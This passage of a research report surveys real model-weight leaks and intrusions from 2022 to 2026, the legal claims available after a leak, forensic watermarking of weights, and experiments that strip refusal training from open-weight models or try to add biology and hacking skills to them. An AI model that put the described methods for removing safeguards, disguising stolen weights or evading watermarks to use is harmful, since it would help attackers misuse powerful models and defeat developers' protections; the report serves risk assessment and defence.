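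A team based mainly at Californian universities followed with Vicuna on 30 March. The team fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 70,000 conversations that people had held with ChatGPT and shared online, and put the cost of training at about $300. It reported that Vicuna reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality based on GPT-4's ratings, but called this evaluation non-scientific. Both groups used distillation to add new behaviour from OpenAI's models to the underlying ability of Meta's LLaMA.

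Alpaca and Vicuna could have appeared on the same dates without the leak, because university researchers were the people Meta had invited to apply for access to LLaMA. The leak mattered more for who could use the results. Vicuna's makers respected Meta's licence by publishing only the difference between their weights and LLaMA's, which users had to add to their own copy of LLaMA. In principle, this meant only people approved by Meta could run Vicuna, but once LLaMA was on file-sharing networks, anyone could download it and run Vicuna too.

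In July 2023 Meta released Llama 2 with a much more permissive licence. Anyone could download the weights after accepting Meta's terms, and companies could use them commercially unless they had more than 700 million monthly users. The leak may have influenced this decision, since it had shown how much outsiders would build on Meta's models and had done the company no obvious harm. But Meta had already published most of an earlier family of language models, OPT, in 2022, and had started training Llama 2 in January 2023, before the leak. Two US senators criticised the company over the leak in June, which if anything was a reason to tighten access. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that one commercial reason for openness was that Meta did not want to depend on competitors' closed platforms. It is therefore unclear how much the leak contributed. A report listed on gentic.news'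 *model leak* page suggests that Meta's newer Spark model would not have open weights, so the company's policy has not moved steadily towards openness.

LLaMA is a poor test of whether a developer keeps its lead after a leak, because Meta gave the successor, Llama 2, to everyone for free. Outsiders never had to choose between improving the leaked model and paying for a better one. The case does show how quickly people abandon a leaked model when a better one is free. By August the Vicuna team had rebuilt its chatbot on Llama 2.

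### Miqu (2024)

Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" uploaded a language model with 70 billion weights to Hugging Face without explanation, and a link to it appeared on 4chan the same day. Users soon suspected that it came from Mistral AI because it used the same instruction format as Mistral's models. VentureBeat reported that it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on the EQ-Bench benchmark. The Decoder's *Unintentional AI leak from Mistral becomes an unexpected powerhouse* described early tests by enthusiasts, in which the model mostly matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, and sometimes beat Mistral Medium, which the company sold only as a service.

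Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" and called it an old model that Mistral had "distributed quite openly". He joked on the Hugging Face page that the poster might consider attribution, but did not demand the model's removal. The leaked copy carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help a developer trace a file.

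The employee had leaked a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer digits to save space. A 70-billion-parameter model takes about 140 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits per weight, and under 50 gigabytes at 5 bits. Quantised files are awkward to train, so an outsider converted Miqu back to a standard format. The conversion could not restore the lost digits, but hobbyists could fine-tune and merge the result. Their models included Midnight Miqu, a merge popular for fiction, and a 120-billion-parameter version that repeated some of Miqu's layers to make it larger.

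Mistral itself had done far more than these hobby projects. Mensch said the company retrained the model from Llama 2 as soon as it had access to its full computing cluster, and finished pre-training on the day it released its first model, Mistral 7B. Llama 2 came out on 18 July 2023 and Mistral 7B on 27 September, so a skilled team with a large cluster needed at most about ten weeks to turn another company's published weights into something far stronger. A thief with similar resources could do the same with stolen weights. This is the best evidence from any of the leaks against step 4 of the snapshot argument, that outsiders cannot improve a copy as fast as the developer improves its own models. The evidence applies to well-funded organisations, since nobody did anything comparable with Miqu after the leak.

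Miqu was already old by Mistral's standards when it leaked. Pre-training had ended four months earlier, and Mensch said the company had made good progress since. On 26 February, less than a month after the leak, Mistral released a stronger model, Mistral Large, which it at first sold only as a service. But Miqu was still better than any model that people outside the company had been able to download from Mistral.

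### The intrusions at Fireworks AI (2026)

Fireworks AI runs models for more than 10,000 customers, including the software companies Notion and Cursor. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) describes how the company's public account of the October 2026 intrusions changed during the investigation. On 6 October, Fireworks found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. In its first bulletin, the company said that the intruder had reached access keys stored by some customers, but that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data. On 9 November, after an investigation with the security firm Palo Alto Networks, Fireworks announced that the intruder had also reached datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts.

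The same update disclosed another intrusion on 24 October, through a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) cites an unnamed person who said tens of thousands of files were involved, some with customer data.

How usable the stolen copy is depends on what "incomplete" means. If the intruder copied only some of a model's files, the copy may not run at all, because a language model passes its input through every layer in turn. But the word could also mean that the model's training was unfinished. *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026) translates it that way in Chinese. Developers save complete copies at intervals during training, and one saved near the end may work almost as well as the final model.

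Fireworks mainly sells access to open-weight models, so the exposed weights may be customers' fine-tuned versions of models that anyone can download. If so, a thief would gain only what the customer's data had added. No one is publicly known to have posted these weights or built anything from them.

杨 reports that Fireworks replaced credentials, removed excess permissions and tightened its network security. It also temporarily stopped customers from uploading and downloading datasets themselves, and moved some training jobs to an isolated environment.

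Most of the known damage came from credentials and data. David describes how a key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks gave access to records from Cursor's coding agents. Credentials in those records led to a tampered software extension, which Cursor served to users for about 11 hours. Uber traced the exposure of driver's licence data to its AI vendor's credentials. The companies all point to Fireworks, but none has confirmed in its statements that a single intrusion caused all the incidents.

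Fireworks linked the attackers to a trade that resells access and leaves the victim to pay for the computing, so they may have had little interest in weights. Greig cites Google investigators who saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day in similar cases. A reseller who copied the weights instead would have to pay for chips to run them, and Banerjee expects that cost to deter thieves from selling a stolen model as a service.

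### Other incidents in 2026

News reports use "leak" and "theft" for many things besides weights. The first stories on gentic.news' *model leak* page are about a company's release plans, rumoured test scores and details of an unreleased model. OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms* (2026) uses "theft" for distillation through large networks of accounts. It also covers a genuine leak, in which a packaging error led Anthropic to publish 500,000 lines of source code for its coding tool, Claude Code. The leak exposed the software around the model but not the model's weights.

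In April 2026 a group of outsiders gained access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of its ability to find security flaws. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that they used details from another firm's data breach and the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models. Anthropic found no sign that the activity went beyond the contractor's systems. Fortune (2026) reported that the group had used the model continuously since its release, though not for cyberattacks, and still had access.

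This is almost the reverse of a weight leak. The group had no copy to keep, but until Anthropic closed the route, it was not limited to one version. One source claimed that the group could also reach other unreleased Anthropic models, and the snapshot argument does not apply to that kind of access.

Mistral suffered a different kind of loss in May. Attackers had poisoned software that other programs depend on, and Mistral AI's *Security advisories* lists versions of the company's own developer packages among those affected. TechRadar's *Hackers threaten to leak Mistral files online* reports that a group called TeamPCP then offered five gigabytes of Mistral's files for up to $25,000. The group said the files included code for training, fine-tuning and delivering models. Mistral confirmed a breach of a code management system, but said the data did not come from its core repositories and its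 research environments were unaffected.

Mistral's large models are far bigger than five gigabytes. If the group's description is accurate, a buyer would get methods but no model, whereas Miqu's holders got only a model.

### How many thefts are confirmed

Bengio and colleagues stated that they knew of no confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. This is compatible with the LLaMA and Miqu cases if theft means taking weights from someone who was guarding them, because Meta and Mistral had both given out copies, and in each case somebody passed one on.

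The NovelAI leak is harder to reconcile with the statement. Intruders broke into Anlatan's repositories, the model appeared online, and the company publicly identified it as its own. That looks like a confirmed theft of weights, three years before the statement. The most likely explanation is that the statement was not meant to cover models like Anlatan's, which was a specialised version of a free image generator. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is about general-purpose AI, and the box that contains the statement discusses expensive closed models. It would be more exact to say that nobody had confirmed the theft of a leading closed model.

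| Incident | What outsiders got | How they got it | Was it a theft of weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NovelAI, 2022 | Complete models, code and backend | Break-in | Yes, of a specialised image model |
| LLaMA, 2023 | Complete weights | Someone reposted files meant for approved researchers | A leak, with no known break-in |
| Miqu, 2024 | Complete weights at reduced precision | A customer's employee posted them | A leak by an insider |
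| Claude Code, March 2026 | Source code | Packaging error | No |
| Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Use of the model | A contractor's credentials | No sign of one |
| Mistral, May 2026 | Code, according to the attackers | Poisoned software packages | No sign of one |
| Fireworks AI, October 2026 | Incomplete weights, datasets, credentials | Misused credentials and a breached cloud provider | Partly: the company confirmed access, but not whose models or how usable they are |

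The Fireworks intrusion is the only 2026 incident that changes the count of confirmed thefts. It was a confirmed break-in that reached model weights, but there is no sign that they belonged to a leading closed model. The number of confirmed thefts of a leading closed model's weights is still zero.

That zero is weak evidence of how often thefts happen. The public knows about NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu because someone posted the files where thousands of people would see them. A state or company that took weights for its own use would have good reason to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it. Uber's alerts never went off when an attacker read its data with a vendor's valid credentials, according to David, and Fireworks took a month to establish that its intruder had reached model weights. If one secret theft in ten became public, there would be a 59% chance (0.9 to the fifth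 power) that five such thefts all stayed hidden, so finding none on the public record would not be surprising.

The public leaks also involved unusually harmless models. NovelAI's model generated images, Meta had judged LLaMA suitable to share with researchers, and Mistral had already given Miqu to customers. All three developers recovered well, but none had lost a model that could give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The cases therefore provide evidence on the commercial half of the snapshot argument, but not on its claim about harm.

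How these models leaked is more relevant to current models. At least one of the three leaks, and probably two, began with people who had permission to hold a copy. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that some developers have committed to protecting their weights against insiders and criminal groups, while others have made no public commitment. It also cites research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most capable attackers, who are also the least likely to post what they steal.

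## Legal claims and tracing after a leak

A developer has no technical way to recall a leaked copy, but it can sue or ask hosting sites to remove the files. Its chances of success depend on who has the weights and how far they have spread. In the United States, where most of the relevant cases come from, it can bring four kinds of claim.

| Claim | Against the leaker or intruder | Against a host | Against a company that builds on the copy | What a court can order |
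|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secret | Strong | Weak once the file is widely available | Good, if the company knew of the theft and the weights are still secret | Stop using or disclosing the secret; pay damages |
| Copyright, if it covers weights | Good | Good, usually through a takedown notice | Good | Stop copying; destroy copies; pay damages |
| Contract or licence | Good, if the leaker had agreed to terms | None | None, unless the company had agreed to terms | Pay damages; sometimes, keep to the terms |
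| Computer-crime law | Strong against an intruder | None | None for merely using the file | Prison or fines; damages in a civil case |

A developer can bring the same claims against an anonymous user as against a company, but it must first identify the user, and someone running a model at home leaves few traces. Foreign states are even harder to reach, because courts can rarely enforce orders against them and prosecutors can seldom arrest the state hackers they charge.

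### How publication can end a trade secret

Lawyers usually treat weights as trade secrets. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026 Comparisons* (2026), a practitioner guide, assigns copyright to an AI system's code and trade-secret law to its weights, datasets and prompts. The Supreme Court of California's *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003) sets out the state's definition, which comes from a model law that most US states have adopted. A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is not generally known, and that its owner makes reasonable efforts to keep secret. People break the law if they acquire a trade secret by theft, bribery or a breach of confidence, or if they use or disclose one when they should know that someone else obtained it that way. A company that knowingly builds on stolen weights can therefore be liable even if it did not steal them.

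The *Bunner* case concerned CSS, the encryption on ordinary DVDs. The DVD Copy Control Association licensed CSS to manufacturers on condition that they keep it confidential. In October 1999, a program called DeCSS that could decrypt DVDs appeared online. Andrew Bunner put it on his website, hoping to help people play DVDs on Linux computers. In November, lawyers for the film industry sent 66 letters demanding that sites remove it, and about 25 sites came down. When the association sued on 27 December, it had found at least 118 web pages in 11 countries that displayed or linked to DeCSS, and about 93 still did. Protesters handed out copies at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts.

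The trial judge ordered the defendants to stop posting the program DeCSS, reasoning that thieves would otherwise have an incentive to publish secrets as widely as possible. The California Supreme Court held that such an order does not violate free speech if trade-secret law justifies it. The California Court of Appeal, in *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004), then decided that trade-secret law did not justify this order. So many people had copied DeCSS before the lawsuit that there was probably no secret left to protect, and the association could not show that CSS was still secret when Bunner posted the program. The ruling concerned a preliminary order, not a final judgment.

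The ruling still leaves a developer some legal options. Posting a secret online does not end its protection if the posting is obscure or brief, so a developer that gets its weights removed within hours may keep its claim against everyone. The original thief can owe damages even after the secret is out, though few individuals could afford to cover the loss of a leading model. If a company has used the secret to get ahead of its competitors, a court may also ban it from further use for long enough to cancel that advantage.

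Trade-secret law works best against private theft by a competitor. As the Court of Appeal observed, such a defendant usually wants to keep the secret as much as the owner does, so there is still a secret for a court order to protect. But the developer may never learn of the theft. After a public leak, the developer knows what happened, but its trade-secret claim against most people who have the weights is at its weakest.

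*Bunner* did not deal with later versions of a secret, but the definition of a trade secret suggests that the weights of an unreleased successor would remain protected as long as the developer guards them, because they are different information from the weights that leaked. The developer could lose protection for anything that the leaked copy reveals about both models, such as a shared architecture. After several leaks, it might also struggle to show that its security efforts were reasonable.

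### Whether copyright covers weights

Copyright would be the most useful claim after a public leak because it applies to people who never agreed to any terms and does not depend on secrecy, but it is unsettled whether copyright covers weights. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (Henderson and Lemley, 2025) argues that in the United States it probably does not. Copyright there requires a human author, and although developers choose the data and the training method, an algorithm sets the weights. The US Copyright Office has compared prompting an image generator to giving instructions to a commissioned artist, which does not make someone the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think a developer's influence on individual weights is at least as indirect. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and they regard weights as purely functional.

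The best argument for copyright protection compares weights to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which a compiler automatically turns into object code, the 1s and 0s that a computer executes. Copying object code is infringement, even though hardly anyone can read it and it exists only to make a machine work. People who download leaked weights also copy the whole file, whereas defendants who won software cases had generally copied only some functional part of a program. Henderson and Lemley reply that object code derives from something a person wrote, while nobody wrote the weights in any form. This seems right for pre-training. A developer has a slightly better case for post-training, where its staff may write example answers, though they still do not choose the numbers in the weights.

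A developer could instead claim that its weights store a collection of works it owns. This would be awkward to argue in court, since authors who sue AI companies make much the same claim, that the weights store their books and pictures.

No recent ruling has settled the question, but a Chinese court has come closest. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart, had trained a model that gives pictures of people a comic-book style, and a competitor, Yiruike, used the model's structure and parameters in its own app. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court ruled for Douyin under unfair-competition law but not under copyright law, according to the National Law Review. OECD's *China's First AI Model Infringement Case* (2026) describes the decision as the first Chinese ruling to protect a model's structure and parameters in this way. The ruling gives developers a claim against competing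 companies even if a copyright claim fails, but probably not against a hobbyist.

European courts have mostly considered whether weights infringe the copyright of people whose work the developer used for training. IP Defender's *UK Court Rules AI Model Weights Not Infringing Copies* reports that the High Court rejected such a claim by the picture agency Getty against Stability AI because the model did not store Getty's works. *Can Model Weights Become Infringing Copies* (2026) cites a preliminary ruling in Munich on 31 July 2026, in a case between the music-rights society GEMA and the song generator Suno, as a reason to check model files for copyright risk. Neither case decides whether a developer owns copyright in its own weights.

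UK law may favour developers more than US law does, because it gives copyright to some computer-generated works that have no human author. According to AIMultiple, a UK report has proposed abolishing this protection, but it remains in force until Parliament acts. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models' weights protected databases* considers whether the EU's separate database right covers weights. That right protects collections whose items people can look up individually. Weights are hard to fit into this definition because a single weight means nothing without the others.

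### Meta's takedown notices over LLaMA

A developer can get copies removed without first proving its claim in court. Under the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a copyright owner can send a host a takedown notice, and a host that promptly removes the material avoids liability for its users' infringement. The user who posted the material can reply with a counter-notice. According to GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, the site then waits 10 to 14 days and restores the material unless the owner has sued.

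Meta used this procedure after the LLaMA leak in March 2023. The programmer Shawn Presser (shawwn on GitHub) explained in *llama-dl* that the leaked files included the personal download link Meta had sent to the leaker, and that the link still worked. Presser published a script that used it to download all four sizes of the model, about 235 gigabytes, in under two hours. Meta disabled the link a couple of hours later, but Presser had copied the files to another storage service and redirected the script there.

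On 20 March an agent for Meta sent GitHub a notice about Presser's repository. Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) named LLaMA as the protected work and described Meta as "the copyright owner and/or the owner of exclusive rights". It did not mention trade secrets or the terms researchers had accepted. Because the agent said most copies of the repository infringed in the same way, GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. Meta also complained about another user's repository, which was offline when Vice published *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*.

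The notices made LLaMA a little harder to find, but the torrent stayed up. The notice to GitHub came about two weeks after Presser's script, and by then other developers had released llama.cpp and Alpaca. By November 2025 Presser's repository was readable on GitHub again, with no explanation on its page. Meta may have withdrawn the notice, or Presser may have filed a counter-notice that Meta did not answer with a lawsuit. To win, Meta would have had to prove that it owned copyright in the weights, and losing would have weakened its position on all its other models.

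In 2007, AACS LA sent letters demanding the removal of a leaked processing key, which provoked people into posting it on hundreds of thousands of pages. The letters were even less successful than its revocations, which at least stopped that key from opening new discs.

Legal letters work better against people who have a public reputation and a project to protect. In May 2026, Meta's representative sent a notice to the Heretic project, which had published modified versions of Meta's open-weight Llama models. The project removed all of these versions, according to Techyon's *Heretic has been served a legal notice by Meta, Inc*. The exact legal claims are not public, according to AI Productivity's *Meta Sends Legal Notice to Heretic, an Open-Source LLM Project*. A small project may well comply with a claim that would fail in court, because fighting it costs too much.

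### Contracts and computer-crime law

Researchers who received LLaMA had agreed to a noncommercial licence, according to *Runaway LLaMA*, so Meta had a contract claim against any of them who passed the weights on. It had no such claim against people who downloaded the torrent, because a contract binds only those who agree to it. The Leaflet's *The Heart of AI is Not the Code; It is the Weights* calls contract drafting the last real line of defence for weights. That may be true for licensed copies, but after a public leak most people who hold the weights have not agreed to a contract.

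A developer might be unable to enforce its terms even against someone who agreed to them. Federal copyright law can override a state-law contract claim that would give copyright-like protection to something copyright does not cover. US courts disagree about when this happens. In 1996 an appeals court enforced a licence that banned commercial use of a database, while in 2024 a California judge dismissed claims by the social network X against a company that had scraped its public posts. Henderson and Lemley expect bans on harmful uses to be enforceable more often than bans on competing with the developer. They knew of no developer that had sued for money or an injunction under its AI terms.

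The main US computer-crime statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who break into a developer's systems, as NovelAI's intruders did. It is much less useful against insiders, because the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that people exceed their authorised access only if they enter a part of a system that is off limits to them. An employee who is allowed to open the weights and then posts them may have broken a contract and trade-secret law, but probably not this statute.

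The statute also does not stop holders from removing a model's safeguards on their own machines, since they are not breaking into anyone's computer. The DMCA bans breaking digital locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office concluded in 2024 that this ban does not cover getting around a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning. A developer that wants to stop a holder from altering the model therefore has to rely on its claims over the copy itself.

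### Identifying a leaked copy

To sue a company that builds on leaked weights, a developer has to show that the company's model derives from its own. It can check the suspect model for a fingerprint, which is a feature the developer's model already has, such as a pattern in its weights or its answers to unusual questions. A fingerprint can show which model someone copied, but not where they got it if every copy is the same. The developer can also tell which copy leaked if it added a different forensic watermark to the weights of each one.

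Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, a study mainly about how far thieves could shrink weights before smuggling them out, tested a watermark of this kind. It stores 128 bits recording a time and a place of origin, such as a data centre or server, plus extra bits for correcting errors. To write the mark, the developer picks R weights at random in one layer and moves each up or down in a secret pattern, by

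6σ / √R

where σ is the standard deviation of the layer's weights. With a million weights, each one moves by only 0.6% of σ. To read a bit, the developer multiplies each weight by +1 or −1 according to the pattern and adds up the results. The small changes all add in the same direction, to a total of 6σ√R, while the weights' ordinary values largely cancel out and leave a random remainder of about σ√R. The mark is therefore about six times as strong as the background.

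The watermark survived fine-tuning in this test. To reduce the risk of damage, Brown and colleagues changed the weights at right angles to the direction in which a sample of further training would push them. They then fine-tuned the model on 1.2 million tokens. Fewer than 3% of the raw bits changed, and error correction recovered the full message. Adding the watermark took a tenth of a second on one data-centre chip.

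This fine-tuning was light, however. The same study used a billion tokens, more than 800 times as many, to restore a model after heavy compression. Merging could also weaken a watermark, since averaging a marked model equally with an unmarked one halves the mark. Brown and colleagues did not test deliberate removal, so their result applies to a holder who does not try to erase the mark.

A thief could also try to disguise the weights by rearranging them without changing what the model does. Brown and colleagues studied this kind of change as a defence, to stop thieves from combining pieces of a model stolen at different times. It alters two grids of weights, the query and key matrices, in ways that cancel out when the model multiplies them together. Because the product stays the same, an attacker can undo much of the scrambling, and a developer could recognise a copy disguised this way by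 comparing the products in the suspect model with those in its own.

These comparisons require the suspect model's weights. A developer can download a file from a public site and check it, but a company that serves a stolen model gives its customers only the model's answers. To inspect that company's weights, the developer would need enough other evidence to persuade a court to order an inspection. The developer has little chance of getting such an order against a foreign intelligence service. When the developer can read the mark, it may learn which server to secure and whom to sue, but everyone who has already downloaded the file can keep using it.

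## Experiments on modifying a model after release

People with leaked weights can keep training them. The snapshot argument depends on the assumption that this gains them little compared with what the developer achieves in the same time. Researchers have tested parts of that assumption on open-weight models.

An open-weight model is a reasonable stand-in for a leaked one because its developer lacks the same powers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two OpenAI models to show this. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to GPT-4o, which it served itself, after outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have rolled back gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

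Leaked models differ somewhat from the open-weight models used in these experiments. Developers who plan to publish their weights expect strangers to alter them, and may remove dangerous material from the training data first. Those who plan to keep their weights secret can rely more on filters and account checks, so a leaked model might have less protection built in. But open-weight models come with documentation and run on standard software, while a leaked file may need some adapting. Most of the experiments also used models with a few billion weights, while the largest current models have trillions.

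### Removing safeguards

Refusal training generally leaves a model's knowledge in place. Someone who wants that knowledge only has to stop the model from refusing, which takes very little training.

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, each with up to 8 billion weights. They tried nine ways of modifying each model, most of them forms of fine-tuning, and searched through 40 settings for each. They then gave the modified models harmful requests and scored the answers from 0 to 1, giving the highest scores to specific and convincing help.

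Fine-tuning can damage a model's other abilities, so a modified model can score as harmful and still be useless. In one case, Qwen3-8B's accuracy on a test of general knowledge and reasoning fell from 59% to 18%. Hossain and colleagues therefore counted only modifications that cut a model's score on that test by at most a tenth. Even with this limit, they raised every model's harmfulness score above 0.74. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached between 0.86 and 0.90. One of these, Mistral-7B-Instruct, had scored 0.64 before modification, so its safeguards were already weak.

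Larger models did no better. In a smaller follow-up, Qwen3-32B reached 0.86 and Llama-3-70B-Instruct reached 0.93 after fine-tuning on just 64 examples.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI got a similar result when they trained the company's own model, gpt-oss-120b, to comply with unsafe requests. Its refusal rate on these requests fell to nearly zero, and it kept its scores on general benchmarks such as GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

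Neither study gives a price for removing refusals, but Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, describe the computing cost as negligible. Many people outside laboratories have removed refusals too, and Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

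Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Hossain and colleagues found that fine-tuning on harmless data made models more willing to help with harmful requests, so a company could cause this by adapting a leaked model to its own paperwork.

These scores mainly measure whether a model complies with requests. The graders judged whether answers were specific and convincing, but nobody checked whether they would work in practice. The harm a compliant model can do depends on its knowledge and how well it carries out long tasks.

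### Adding a specialised skill

OpenAI's study of gpt-oss is the most thorough public attempt to add dangerous skills to a finished model. Before the model's release in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as capable as they could in biology and hacking. They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They mainly used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They used the same training software that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models.

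For biology, Wallace and colleagues gave the model a web browser and trained it on a mix of public and in-house questions. On a test requiring long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified model beat the experts' baseline. The modified model fell short of experts on a test of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. Overall, it was about as good as o3, a closed OpenAI model of the time, on tests run with the non-profit SecureBio, and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser. They attribute most of the improvement to the browser and to the model no longer refusing, rather than to new biological skill.

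The hacking experiment achieved much less. The team trained the model on 264 security puzzles and then tested it on professional-level ones. Its score rose slightly, but within the margin of error. It solved none of the tasks in simulated computer networks without hints, before or after the training.

The model had never refused these hacking tasks, so removing refusals could not improve its results. Browsing did not help much either. The modified model did not try to use the browser in 74% of cases, and found something useful in only 4%. Most of its failures had little to do with security. It managed its time badly, struggled with tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks, and a short period of extra training on hacking did not fix the weaknesses that remained.

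An attacker could also let the model try again until it succeeds. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker might be able to make that many attempts while searching a copy of a program for flaws, but on a live network they would probably attract attention long before the last one.

OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that the modified model did not reach the company's "High" risk level in either field, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). A model reaches that level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI had a commercial interest in this conclusion, but it also had better training tools than nearly anyone who might misuse the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they used small datasets and simple tools, and did not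 try further pre-training on biology texts.

The result applies to a model that was below the risk level before anyone altered it. A leading model that leaks today may already have the skill in question, in which case nobody would need to add it. Wallace and colleagues warned that even small open models might reach the "High" level if progress continued at the same pace.

Adding a skill can take very few resources when it is close to what the model already does and the right data is available. Maiwald and colleagues showed this with protein language models, which learn patterns in amino acid sequences. Developers often leave viral proteins out of the training data for these models to prevent misuse. The team trained models of several sizes without viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the missing sequences until they predicted viral proteins as well as models trained on the full dataset.

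| Weights in the model | Computing needed to catch up (10¹⁸ operations) | Cost at $4 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|
| 150 million | 0.29–0.44 | $1–$1.50 |
| 650 million | 4.1–4.6 | $14–$15 |
| 3 billion | 14–24 | $47–$79 |

The team stated the dollar cost only for the largest model, and the costs for the other two are calculated using the same conversion. By a rough calculation, fine-tuning the largest model took less than half a percent of the computing used to train it. Fine-tuning made the models slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the loss was only about a tenth the size of the gain.

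The protein models lacked data on one more family of sequences, which was available in a public database. gpt-oss needed better planning and persistence to become good at hacking, and there is no database for teaching those skills. Someone with leaked weights can therefore expect to add publicly available knowledge to a model much faster than they can improve its planning and persistence.

### Bringing old knowledge up to date

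A leaked model has no information about events after its training data ends. Its holders can train it on newer text or let it search for information while it answers.

Giving a model relevant text along with a question about new information generally works better than training it further. Ovadia and colleagues compared the two methods in *Fine-Tuning or Retrieval?* (2023), using language models with about 7 billion weights and questions about events too recent to be in the models' training data. Further training on relevant articles improved the answers a little. Supplying passages from the same articles with each question improved them far more, without changing the weights.

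*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports a more extreme test, using models that had barely encountered dangerous biology because the researchers had removed most text about it from the training data. The models remained ignorant of the subject even after a great deal of fine-tuning. The team then wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the models answered them well when the prompt included the relevant abstract.

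The test made this easy because the researchers had already picked out abstracts that contained the answers. Finding a reliable source and combining it with others is harder. O'Brien and colleagues also note that a person who can search for dangerous information could read it without a model.

These limits matter less for ordinary uses. A search engine can supply a leaked model with a tax rule introduced after its training, or with the manual for the latest version of a programming library. The model's outdated knowledge therefore gives its developer little protection against anyone who can connect the model to a search engine. But the hacking experiment with gpt-oss suggests that search doesn't make a model better at reasoning about the results.

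### Raising general ability

In 2023 it looked as if outsiders could make large general improvements to a model cheaply. In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, published that year, Davidson, Denain and colleagues reviewed methods such as teaching a model to use tools, prompting it better and choosing the best of several answers. They estimated that most of these methods improved benchmark results as much as using five times the computing power in training, and that fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

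Those estimates date from when developers did comparatively little work after pre-training. Finished models now include much of what outsiders could then add. Wallace and colleagues did not expect their further training to produce large general gains, because gpt-oss had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. A leaked base model, taken from before this stage, would leave outsiders more room for cheap improvement.

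Results from distillation have changed in a similar way. Alpaca and Vicuna learned to behave like chatbots from another model's answers, but they started from a model that could only continue text. Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss on successful hacking solutions from a forerunner of o3, and this made no difference to its hacking ability. None of the extra methods they tried for hacking added more than four percentage points. This was one experiment in one field, and the teacher was not far ahead of the student. A much stronger successor model might be a better teacher, though its developer would be watching for people who collect its answers in bulk.

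Developers make big improvements to old weights by spending heavily. The Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Maier (2026) concludes in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the model has the same base as its predecessor, Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights, and differs mainly in its later training. Moonshot used substantially more computing for reinforcement learning, across hundreds of kinds of task, and reworked its training software so that the extra computing would improve the model. So a base model can still have a lot of room for improvement when its first version is released. To make such improvements, a thief would need the tasks, the software and the chips as well as the weights.

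Continued pretraining is even more expensive. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes a model the company built by continuing to pretrain an earlier one on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images, nearly 50,000 times as much data as O'Brien and colleagues used in their largest fine-tuning attack.

A rough price is easy to work out. Training takes about six operations per token for each weight in use, and K2.5 uses about 32 billion of its weights at a time:

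6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

At the chip speed and rental price that Maiwald and colleagues assumed, this comes to about 2.4 million chip-hours, or just under $10 million, excluding staff, data collection and failed attempts. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a leaked base model would save its holders a great deal. But they would need a large cluster, a team that can run it and trillions of tokens of good data, which few organisations other than AI developers have.

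Mistral took about ten weeks to retrain Llama 2 into the model that later leaked as Miqu. An organisation that can do this can also start from the best open-weight model, so it would gain from a stolen model only to the extent that the stolen one was better.

### Weights that resist modification

Once the weights have been leaked or released, the only defences left are those the developer has built into them. Some are designed to make refusals harder to train away, some are designed to erase dangerous knowledge from a finished model, and others prevent the model from learning that knowledge at all.

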